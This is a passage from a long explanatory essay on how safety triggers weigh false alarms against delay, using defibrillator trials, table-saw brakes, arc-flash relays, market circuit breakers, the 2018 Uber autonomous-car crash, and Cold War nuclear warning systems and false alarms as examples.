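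The high-rate group mainly tested a stricter definition of danger, and only the delayed group tested a long wait. Summaries can blur this difference. For example, *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes both methods but gives figures for the benefit from the high-rate group alone. The trial is therefore strong evidence that waiting prevents needless treatment, but only suggestive evidence that it saves lives. The finding on needless treatment still needs some care, because the delayed group's devices also used different software to recognise rhythms from the upper chambers of the heart.

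A later randomised trial, ADVANCE III, better isolated the effect of waiting longer. Devices in one group acted when 18 of the last 24 heartbeats were too fast, and those in the other group required 30 of the last 40. At 200 beats a minute, 18 beats take 5.4 seconds and 30 take 9 seconds. *Optimal Strategies* reports that the longer count led to fewer inappropriate shocks without increasing fainting. The two groups' death rates did not differ significantly.

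The longer delays also reduced treatment that doctors class as appropriate. In MADIT-RIT, 22 percent of patients in the conventional group received therapy for a real ventricular arrhythmia, against 9 percent in the high-rate group and 6 percent in the delayed group. Patients in the latter two groups did not die more often, as they should have if all those arrhythmias had been deadly, so many of the arrhythmias must have stopped on their own or done little harm. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* points out that ending an arrhythmia with a shock does not prove that the patient would otherwise have died. The sensor detected the fast rhythm correctly, but the device's early response also depended on a forecast that the rhythm would last, which was often wrong. Measuring for a few more seconds showed whether the rhythm did last, so the device no longer had to rely on that forecast.

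Nobody has fully explained why deaths fell. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues reanalyzed the trial's data to look for the cause in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*. One possible explanation is that needless pacing and shocks injure a weak heart or set off a worse rhythm, which would make C_F, the harm from a false alarm, much larger than doctors had assumed.

Waiting also carries risks. In *AHA*, Stuart quotes an editorial by the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff, who advised doctors to adopt the principle of "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". Wilkoff accepted that devices would then systematically miss some important arrhythmias, but judged that patients would still live longer overall. The delayed setting limits these risks by shortening the wait as the danger rises. A heart beating 180 times a minute usually still pumps some blood,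 so the device can watch it for a minute. At 250 beats a minute, the device has little time to decide, so it waits only 2.5 seconds.

Practice changed after the trial. Doctors in Japan had generally set devices to treat tachycardia from 150–170 beats a minute, according to *Survival benefit of primary prevention implantable cardioverter‐defibrillator/cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator*. The new recommendation was to start at 170 or above and either wait 60 seconds or only record the rhythm. Some doctors have set the rate limit even higher. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treat nothing below 220 beats a minute. Only 1.9 percent had symptoms from an untreated arrhythmia between 170 and 220, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the setting. The registry had no randomised comparison group, and it supports a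 higher limit rather than a longer wait.

### Table saws

A table saw's spinning blade sticks up through a flat surface, and the operator pushes wood into the blade by hand. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's proposed *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimates that American emergency departments treated 26,500 blade injuries in 2017, including 2,800 amputations.

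In 2004, the American manufacturer SawStop began selling a saw that stops when it detects skin. According to an earlier Commission proposal in the Federal Register (2017), the blade carries a small electrical signal, which changes when a person touches the blade because the human body conducts electricity. The change releases a spring that forces an aluminium block into the teeth. The blade's momentum then drives it below the table, typically within 5 milliseconds of detection. To use the saw again, the owner must remove the brake cartridge and the blade stuck in it, then install a new cartridge and often a new blade.

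This saw acts only on contact, when the injury has already begun, but it is fast enough to limit the harm. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 5 millimetres in 5 milliseconds, so the operator is likely to get a cut instead of losing a finger.

Contact is good evidence, but the sensor detects conductivity rather than skin, so wet wood can set off the brake, as can metal that the operator is holding. The saw has a bypass mode for such materials, which prevents the false alarm by turning off the protection. The saw automatically returns to normal mode once the operator switches it off and the blade stops, so an operator who forgets about the bypass is still protected on the next job.

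The German manufacturer Altendorf sells a saw that acts before a hand touches the blade. Altendorf's *World First* (2022) describes its Hand Guard system, in which two cameras monitor the area around the blade and software detects hands. When a hand comes too close, lights on the saw's hood turn from green to red. If it comes closer, the blade slows noticeably. At the third stage, the blade stops and drops below the table within a quarter of a second. The saw and blade are undamaged, and the operator can start again after about ten seconds. The company says that gloves, damp wood and metal do not interfere with detection.

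The cameras can measure how close a hand is to the blade, but the injury is still a prediction. Operators bring their hands close to the blade in ordinary work and nearly always stop or turn away. *Computer Bild*, a press article on Altendorf's site, gives the company's claim that the system triggers in time even when a hand moves at one metre per second. At that speed the hand covers 25 centimetres in a quarter of a second, so the system's slow response may require the software to act while the hand is still that far away.

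Triggering early is worthwhile because the reset is cheap. Suppose that a ruined cartridge and blade and the lost working time cost $150, a ten-second stop after lowering the blade harmlessly costs 20 cents, and a serious hand injury costs $50,000. By the threshold formula, C_F / (C_F + C_M), destroying the cartridge is worthwhile if the chance of injury is above about 1 in 330, and lowering the blade is worthwhile if it is above about 1 in 250,000. If one close approach in 100,000 would end in an injury, a saw should react to every close approach when the response is harmless, but not when it wrecks the blade. These numbers are invented, but the two thresholds are so far apart that the conclusion would hold even if the numbers changed a lot.

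If a saw stopped every time a hand came close, its owner would still switch the system off. Altendorf's lights and slowdown reduce this problem because most operators will pull back before the blade drops.

Two other makers have designed systems that lower the blade without destroying it. The Bosch REAXX detected skin contact in the same way as SawStop's saw, then fired a piston that pushed the blade under the table. The cartridge held two charges, so the owner could turn it round after the first firing and replace it after the second. The saw acted only on contact because its sensor could not detect anything earlier. A US trade ruling in 2017 barred imports of the saw for infringing SawStop's patents. Felder's system, which the CPSC describes in its 2023 proposal, uses an electric field around the blade to sense a hand before contact. Electromagnets then push the blade down within milliseconds.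 Felder offers the system only on its most expensive sliding saw.

The Commission's proposed rule allowed either kind of evidence, as long as the saw passed a test. In the test, a probe standing in for a finger approaches the blade at one metre per second, and the saw may cut it no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. A saw could pass by reacting quickly to contact or by reacting earlier to an approach. In 2023 the Commission expected the rule to prevent or reduce about 49,000 injuries a year, with net benefits of at least $1.28 billion. It withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025 and said it does not intend to issue a final rule (Federal Register, 2025).

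### Arc-flash relays

Electrical engineers can sometimes get a second kind of evidence with almost no delay. An arc flash is a violent discharge through the air between conductors in electrical equipment, and it can burn workers several metres away. The energy it releases is proportional to how long it lasts, so a protective relay, which measures the current and signals a circuit breaker to open, has to act fast.

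A surge in current doesn't always indicate an arc flash, because a large motor also draws a surge when it starts. Relays near the power source also wait before tripping, so that the breaker closest to a fault can open first and the rest of the building keeps its power. Light from the arc is a much faster signal, but a sensor that responds only to light can shut off the power when the lighting in the room changes. *Add Trip Security to Arc-Flash Detection for Safety and Reliability* (Zeller and Scheer, 2008) recommends a relay that trips the breaker only if it detects intense light and excess current at the same time.

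In a calculated example with an arc of 23,600 amperes, a conventional relay takes 0.69 seconds to respond and the breaker takes another 0.08 seconds to open. A relay that combines light detection with fast current detection responds in 2.5 milliseconds, which cuts the total from 0.77 to 0.086 seconds. The energy reaching a worker 91 centimetres away falls from 29 to 3.2 calories per square centimetre, and the distance within which unprotected skin could suffer second-degree burns falls from 24 to 2.5 metres.

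This relay requires more evidence than the conventional one and still acts much sooner. The conventional relay's delay helped it identify which breaker should open, but the light sensor can do this immediately because it sits inside the equipment it protects. A long delay can also make a smaller fault more harmful. In the same example, a 20,000-ampere arc releases slightly more energy than the stronger one because the conventional relay responds more slowly to the lower current.

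Light and current are useful together because they usually have different sources of false alarms, such as a bright lamp for light and a starting motor for current. Suppose that stray light and harmless current surges each occur ten times a year and last one second. If they are independent, they will overlap about once in 160,000 years. This figure would not hold if a single event could cause both. For example, some breakers emit a flash when they interrupt a fault elsewhere on the line, so bright light and high current occur together.

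Zeller and Scheer also warn that some systems set the current limit below the normal load, so the condition for excess current is always met and only the light sensor determines whether the system acts. Designers do this to save time, since many standard current detectors need 6 to 20 milliseconds. Zeller and Scheer instead use a current detector as fast as the light sensor.

Confirming light with a second signal is worthwhile because a needless power cut can stop a factory, and the second signal arrives within milliseconds, adding little to the 83 milliseconds the breaker needs to open. The threshold formula alone might justify acting on light without confirmation, since a needless cut is usually reversible. Manufacturers also limit how much a false alarm can shut down. In one arrangement in Littelfuse's *Arc-Flash Protection Relays*, the relay first opens only the local breaker, and opens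 the main breaker upstream only if the local one fails.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

Stock exchanges use a trigger that pauses trading after a loss has occurred. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a page for US investors, the American rule compares the S&P 500 index with its previous day's close. Falls of 7 and 13 percent each halt trading across the market for 15 minutes if they occur before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent, the third level, ends trading for the day, and NYSE's *MWCB FAQ* states that this level applies at any time of day.

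Regulators introduced such halts in 1988 after the crash of October 1987. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the first rules stopped trading for one hour after the Dow Jones index fell 250 points and for two hours after it fell 400. The SEC approved shorter halts in 1996 and higher limits in 1997. A fixed number of points is a smaller percentage of a higher index, so the old rule became more sensitive as the market grew. The limits are now percentages, which the exchanges convert into points every day.

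Trading halts when a measured fall in price reaches a set limit, regardless of whether the fall is forecast to continue. The halt is temporary and gives investors time to find out whether the news justifies the price. But because investors know the rule, someone who wants to sell today and fears that trading is about to stop has a reason to sell immediately. These sales push the price closer to the limit, which gives others the same reason to sell. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

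China's experience in January 2016 is the best-known example. Its new circuit breaker took effect at the start of the year and tracked the CSI 300 index of large companies. A 5 percent move in either direction halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended it for the day. The breaker closed the markets on 4 and 7 January. For 7 January, HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016) recorded the 5 percent fall at 9:42 and a halt until 9:57. A further HKEX notice announced that trading had ended for the day from 9:58, one minute after it had resumed.

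That evening the regulator suspended the mechanism. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman, Deng Ge, as saying that the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, reports that the regulator thought the mechanism had amplified volatility. Analysts told Fortune that the limits were too low and too close together. The Chinese limits were two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two American ones, so investors who returned from the pause knew that a small further fall would lock them in until the next day.

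We cannot tell from the events in China how much of the fall the breaker caused, because the market was already under pressure. Later research gives stronger support for the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with a breaker to an identical one without. As prices approach the limit in the model, volatility rises sharply, trading surges, and a halt becomes more likely. The paper's analysis of market data supports these predictions. It also finds that a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, so the magnet effect alone does not justify abolishing halts.

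Evidence from China is consistent with this but narrower. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts on the two days in January failed to calm the market and made prices slower to adjust to news. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studies shares that were rising towards their individual daily limits during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of those limits became six times as strong when the index was within 3 percent of the market-wide limit, but this result is based on a small group of shares.

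The Chinese regulator's trigger changed the prices it measured. A second sensor would not have helped, because nobody doubted that prices had fallen. Investors, and presumably rival governments, respond to a trigger they can see coming, whereas a heart does not beat faster because an ICD is about to act. Designers can weaken this effect by measuring something else. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a mathematical model that the effect is smaller when a halt is tied to a set level of volatility instead of a set price. Wider gaps between limits should also help. Even so, Chen questioned the frequent American halts in an interview with MIT Sloan, asking whether a market absorbing a major shock to the real economy needed to be paused.

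### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's engineers had programmed the software to delay emergency braking by one second, to avoid braking hard for hazards that did not exist. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records.

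| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified the woman | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Radar detected her, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her; the software predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | The software predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
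| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | The software again predicted no movement into the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | She was partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Steering around her was no longer possible; the one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | The delay ended; an alarm sounded and the software began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | The human operator took the steering wheel |

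The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the crash, mainly because of a planned right turn at the next junction.

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, and other vehicles had already run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times while the software was driving. The NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false alarms. It accepts that briefly suppressing an action may make technical sense when developers expect the system to make mistakes, but it criticises Uber for combining that delay with other choices that left nothing else to protect the pedestrian.

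One of those choices was that, after the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision within its limits on braking force and on how quickly that force could build up. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even if hard braking would have made the impact less severe. At 1.2 seconds before impact, preventing this collision already required more braking than the limits allowed. If Uber had removed only the delay, the software would have sounded the alarm and begun slowing the car gradually one second earlier, but it would not have made an emergency stop.

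The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. By a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, braking immediately at the software's maximum force would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, which would have kept the impact above 30 mph. To get the full benefit of removing the delay, Uber would also have had to raise that limit and allow hard braking to make a crash less severe.

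Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, with its system braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them, partly because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, gave similar results. Volvo's system would have acted only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, which suggests that the one second Uber gave up was very valuable.

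The sensors had detected an object for 4.4 seconds before that second began, but the software failed to predict where it was going. The software assigned detected objects likely goals, such as following a traffic lane, but could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the pedestrian, it also discarded the record of her earlier movement. The car needed a forecast of what she was about to do rather than more evidence that something was there, because by the time she was fully in its lane, it could no longer stop within its limits.

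The NTSB names the human operator's inattention as the probable cause. The operator was streaming a video on a phone and looked down from about six seconds until one second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash. The NTSB also blames Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, including its failure to guard against people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross, possibly while impaired by drugs, also contributed.

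Uber intended the one-second delay partly as time for the human operator to confirm the danger and take over. The software gave no alarm when the delay began, so a distracted operator had no reason to look up. An ICD charges while it waits, and Altendorf's saw turns on a red light before it drops the blade. Uber's car could have sounded an alarm and braked gently while the software checked the hazard, which would have done little harm if the hazard proved false.

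When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften unavoidable crashes and let the brakes build force four times as quickly. It also kept Volvo's system switched on and put two people in each car again. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about faster traffic. The revised software could also predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, and it kept the record of an object's movement when the object's classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to avoid her.

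## What counts as proof of a nuclear attack?

No country has fired a nuclear missile at another, so designers of nuclear warning systems have had to rely largely on reasoning to decide what evidence would justify a response. In the 1980s one Soviet programme looked for signs that the West intended to attack, while the Soviet military planned to wait for nuclear explosions before launching its missiles. The United States looks for missiles in flight and checks any detection with a second type of sensor.

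### RYAN and the search for intent

In May 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began RYAN, a programme to warn of a surprise nuclear attack by the West. The name is short for the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Historians know the programme's methods mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, and from the files of the Stasi, the East German secret police. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, introduces a set of the Stasi files and comments on them.

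Neither the KGB nor the Stasi had an agent who could report an American decision to attack, so they looked for things that an observer could see and count. A KGB catalogue of November 1984 lists 292 political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic indicators. Officers were to watch the White House car park, the stocks in blood banks, the heads of churches and banks, and the treatment of the most important documents in the US National Archives. In 1986 the Stasi reported that it covered 226 of the 292 indicators, to varying degrees.

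Some indicators, such as a mass slaughter of cattle, matched the Warsaw Pact's own preparations for war. Fischer considers the whole scheme out of date because it suited an age when states needed weeks to mobilise. A third of American strategic forces stood on permanent alert and could have attacked without most of these preparations.

Military exercises were a particular problem because they rehearse the steps of a real attack. The catalogue lists large exercises as a warning sign in themselves because they raise forces' readiness. NATO's autumn exercises in 1983 included an airlift of 16,000 American troops on flights that kept radio silence. In the last exercise, a command exercise called Able Archer 83, staff put on protective gear, moved to an alternate headquarters and practised a new message format for releasing nuclear weapons. The following year's catalogue contains indicators that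 match the airlift, the protective gear and the change in communications. One harmless exercise could therefore set off many of the 292 indicators at once.

The KGB also had good sources inside NATO headquarters, who described NATO's procedures for detecting a Warsaw Pact attack in time to defend against it. This did not reassure the KGB, which concluded that NATO could use the same procedures to prepare its own attack, and so treated evidence of defence as possible evidence of aggression.

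Gordievsky described a "vicious circle" in which Moscow required its officers abroad to send alarming information even if they doubted it, then became alarmed by their reports and asked for more. An officer could report that the lights were on late at a defence ministry without believing that this meant war. Because headquarters had asked for such reports, receiving them was weak evidence of Western plans.

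Accounts differ on how the KGB combined the signs. Gordievsky reported that a large computer model in the Soviet defence ministry assigned numbers and relative weights to military, economic and psychological factors. Some later accounts say it had more than 40,000 weighted elements. In the Stasi files, Fischer found no evidence that either service ranked or weighted the 292 indicators, and no stated total at which analysts would conclude that an attack was coming. The two descriptions may concern different things, because Gordievsky's model calculated the balance of power between the blocs. Even with a precise figure for that balance, analysts could not tell from it whether the stronger side had decided to attack.

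In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy director of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart Markus Wolf that the indicators needed revision and spoke of the problem of "not getting deceived". Wolf wanted constant checks on whether a development was really a crisis. KGB cables said that early warning would allow Soviet forces to take "retaliatory measures", but a warning of intent comes before there is any attack to retaliate against. Fischer thinks the logic of the programme pointed to a pre-emptive strike.

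### Perimeter and the wait for explosions

Soviet missile forces had a much stricter standard of evidence. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) reconstructs it from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, since hardly any documents on the accidents are available. In the late 1960s a government commission rejected the idea of launching missiles based on a warning and recommended that the Soviet Union absorb an attack and then retaliate.

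In peacetime the Soviet launch system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system raised an alarm, a duty officer would connect the political and military leaders by secure telephone. They could then send a "preliminary command", which switched on the channels for transmitting a launch order but did not launch anything. This step saved time later and did no harm if the alarm was false. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally from sensors that detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could still decide not to respond. Podvig writes that they might have treated a single explosion as an accident.

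This plan would fail if the first explosions killed everyone who could give the order, so the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a backup system of rockets that could fly over the country and transmit launch orders directly to missile silos. A reserve command post could use Perimeter only if the leaders had activated it with the preliminary command, sensors had registered nuclear explosions, and the post had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

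Like a dead-man switch, Perimeter responded to silence, but it also required evidence of an explosion, so a broken cable that cut off Moscow would not have been enough to trigger it. A single accidental explosion in Moscow might in principle have met both conditions, but the system also had to be activated beforehand, which the explosion could not have done.

Writers disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* quotes a 1993 New York Times story in which the system itself signals the rockets once its sensors detect an attack and communications fail. The journalist David Hoffman later described three duty officers in a deep bunker who would have to decide whether to launch the rockets. According to Podvig, Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which leaders would switch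 on in a dangerous period after notifying the adversary. The idea lacked support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way. Podvig's account is the best supported, though nobody outside Russia knows how much freedom the officers in the bunker had.

American missile crews work with a milder dead-man switch. Every six hours, the equipment prompts them to send their missiles what amounts to a stand-down order. If they do not respond within ten minutes, it starts checking for a launch command from an airborne command post. According to The War Zone, nothing launches unless someone sends a valid code. The missing signal changes who can give the order, but it does not count as evidence of an attack.

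### Dual phenomenology and the two American standards

The United States tries to confirm an attack before the first explosion by using *dual phenomenology*, checking one type of sensor against another that relies on a different physical principle. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), satellites detect the heat of a missile's burning motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then detect the missile itself, within minutes for a submarine-launched missile and several minutes later for one launched from the Soviet Union. A forest fire may register on a heat sensor as a rocket motor, but it does not return a radar echo from space.

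US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of American nuclear forces, gave a more recent description in SI 534-16, an instruction it issued in September 2011. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines the redacted version his institute obtained and cautions that newer rules may have replaced the instruction. It requires warning of an attack on North America to be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous", because the president may use that warning to decide whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

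Commanders in regions such as Korea or the Persian Gulf work to a different standard, which the instruction calls "assured" warning. Short-range missiles arrive so quickly that the system prioritizes the fastest possible report over an unambiguous one and accepts "the increased likelihood of false event reports". The recipients mainly use these reports to protect their own forces, who may die if they wait for radar confirmation but lose only a little time if they take cover because of a false alarm.

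The same infrared satellites serve both standards. A control station in Colorado sends regional reports over one network and strategic reports over another. The same sensors can meet both standards because their false-alarm rate depends partly on the rule for releasing a report. According to the instruction, the relationship between detection and false reports is adjustable, but false reports "can never be eliminated". A single reading can therefore be strong enough to send soldiers to a shelter but far too weak to justify a nuclear launch, because an irreversible action requires stronger evidence than a precaution that does little harm if the alarm is false. However, regional reports also support attacks on enemy launchers, and the argument for such precautions does not cover those attacks.

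Sharing sensors has two drawbacks. A fault in a satellite or ground station can mislead regional commanders and the president's advisers at the same time. An operator can also assign a missile to the wrong category, which the instruction lists as a reporting error because the category prompts different actions at different levels of command. Hayes worries that the warning system could now pass a regional mistake to the centre and amplify it within minutes.

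Some other safeguards are weaker than they sound. Full regional coverage requires two satellites to view the area from different angles. This helps to locate a missile and identify its type, but both satellites detect heat, so their agreement is not dual phenomenology. In peacetime an operator must take two actions to release a regional report, such as pressing a button twice. This prevents accidental releases but not errors of judgement, and in a crisis, when a false report would do the most damage, the site commander may allow release with a single action.

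Hayes also objects to the constant demand for "unambiguous" information. He considers this demand misleading, if not delusional, because real-world information is usually degraded. Copple made a similar complaint about warnings of surprise attack.

Software that reports an explosion only when several sensors agree also misses more explosions than if each sensor could report alone. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a War on the Rocks article by Nuño and Standley, a naval officer and a scientist who managed research on detecting nuclear explosions, calls this "silent sensor syndrome." If three sensors each detect 90 percent of explosions and fail independently, 99.9 percent of explosions will be detected by at least one sensor, but only 73 percent by all three. Designers can compensate by installing more sensors than the rule requires, which costs money.

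### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Ambiguous readings were common during the Cold War. In 1979 American command posts held 1,544 routine telephone conferences to evaluate readings that proved harmless or to handle sensor changes. They held another 78 about launches that might have threatened North America. Officers called a threat assessment conference, the next level up, four times in 1979 and the first half of 1980. According to Hart and Goldwater, they had never called the highest-level conference, which brings in the president.

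Two of those four conferences followed real sensor readings. In October 1979, a radar detected a rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a missile. In March 1980, one of four missiles launched in a Soviet training exercise appeared to threaten a wider area than expected. The other two conferences and the best-known Soviet false alarm had different causes.

| Date | What the displays showed | What was missing | Who checked |
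|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A full-scale Soviet attack | Launch reports from the other warning systems | American command posts, in a threat assessment conference |
| 3 June 1980 | Between 2 and 2,020 missiles, with different numbers at different posts | Any detection by satellites or radars, and a plausible pattern of attack | Duty officers at the command posts, who compared the displays with the sensor data |
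| 6 June 1980 | About 2,000 missiles at one post and 6 at another | Any detection by satellites or radars | The same command posts |
| 26 September 1983 | Several missiles from the United States | Visual confirmation in the satellite's picture | Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, and his crew |

In November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack reached the live displays of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that operators found it so convincing because it imitated an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles, and because other command posts saw it too. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) notes that press reports blamed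 someone for loading the wrong tape, but that NORAD's commander later said his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

According to an often-told story, on one of these nights Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a phone call reporting that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then a second call raising the number to 2,200. One minute before he planned to call the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

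The June 1980 false alarms came from a faulty chip that cost less than 50 cents. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs what followed. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed two missiles from submarines and then, 18 seconds later, 200. About two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board.

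The false numbers then reappeared at other posts. NORAD judged them false at 2:40, but nine minutes later a Pentagon officer called a threat assessment conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes. Hart and Goldwater say the conference was held to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous and sees no good reason the incident did not end much earlier. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the bomber crews started their engines again.

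Starting the engines was a reversible precaution, and Hart and Goldwater defend it because bombers have only minutes to escape an attack. That defence is weaker for 6 June. NORAD already knew by then that the system could produce false numbers, and Strategic Air Command kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the others had ended their conference.

The false data in November 1979 and June 1980 entered the warning system after the sensors, so a second type of sensor was useful only if its readings reached officers by another route. Strategic Air Command received data directly from the satellites and from the radars used to detect submarine-launched missiles. Its data from the other radars passed through NORAD, where the faults occurred. After the June alarms, NORAD changed the format of the test message and installed a display of the data it was sending. Under most conditions, the duty officer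 at Strategic Air Command then had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

Petrov's alarm came from sensors in a Soviet satellite system that had entered service nine months earlier. The system reported one launch from the United States and then several more. Petrov's crew found no fault in the equipment or software, but they could not see the launches in the satellite's picture, and Petrov reported a false alarm. An official commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Podvig considers the usual story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war an exaggeration, because the alarm would probably have been recognized as false anyway and Soviet leaders could at most have sent the preliminary command at that stage.

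Petrov also relied on a judgement about intent. He thought that a sudden American attack was unlikely and that a real one would involve more than a few missiles. This helped him recognise a false alarm, but similar reasoning can lead people to dismiss evidence of a real attack. On 7 December 1941, two American privates in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft on radar, tested their equipment and found no fault. Headquarters, which was expecting friendly bombers, told them not to worry, and within minutes Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor. Nuño and Standley fear that officers who consider a surprise nuclear attack impossible would explain away the evidence in the same way.

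### How dangerous was Able Archer 83?

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its staff rehearsed releasing nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first.

The case for serious danger rests largely on American intelligence. Perroots's *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989) describes a report that the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots ran intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise. The American system for tracking signs of war never registered the alert, and he judged at the time that there was too little evidence to raise the readiness of real forces. In a passage published by the National Security Archive, he later wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would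 have given had he known the rest. According to the Archive, a presidential advisory board called his restraint "fortuitous, if ill-informed" in 1990. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that the board also concluded that the United States may have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

Sceptics have looked more closely at records from the Soviet side. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, finds that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" during the exercise, so it could not have raised the alarm. In 1981 Andropov, who led the Soviet Union by 1983, told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Miles argues that Western documents can honestly record a mistaken belief that war was close.

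The dispute is partly about dates. An American intelligence message from December 1983 linked the Soviet alert to an exercise on 2–11 November, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter based on an Air Force report, rejects those dates. Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* dates the exercise, Able Archer, to 7–11 November and notes Miles's finding that the alert in East Germany and Poland began and ended before then. If Miles is right, the alert cannot have been a response to Able Archer itself, though it may have been a response to the wider series of exercises.

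American officials also changed their minds about the war scare. An intelligence assessment of May 1984 treated it as propaganda, but the 1990 board believed that Soviet fears were real and that American analysts had underestimated them. The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* reports that the State Department has since removed 15 pages on the subject from its official history, after a court upheld the CIA's refusal to release Perroots's account.

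There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared an attack in the early 1980s, and some evidence that Soviet air units took precautions around the time of the exercise. No published record shows that the leadership considered a first strike. Perroots's decision not to raise NATO's readiness is the more useful precedent, because he was looking at signs of what the other side might be preparing, and raising readiness would have given Soviet observers new signs of the same kind.

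### Launching on warning or waiting for explosions

*Launch on warning* means firing missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead explodes. American officials usually call their version "launch under attack". The Soviet phrase "launch from under attack" meant launching during the attack but only after the first explosions.

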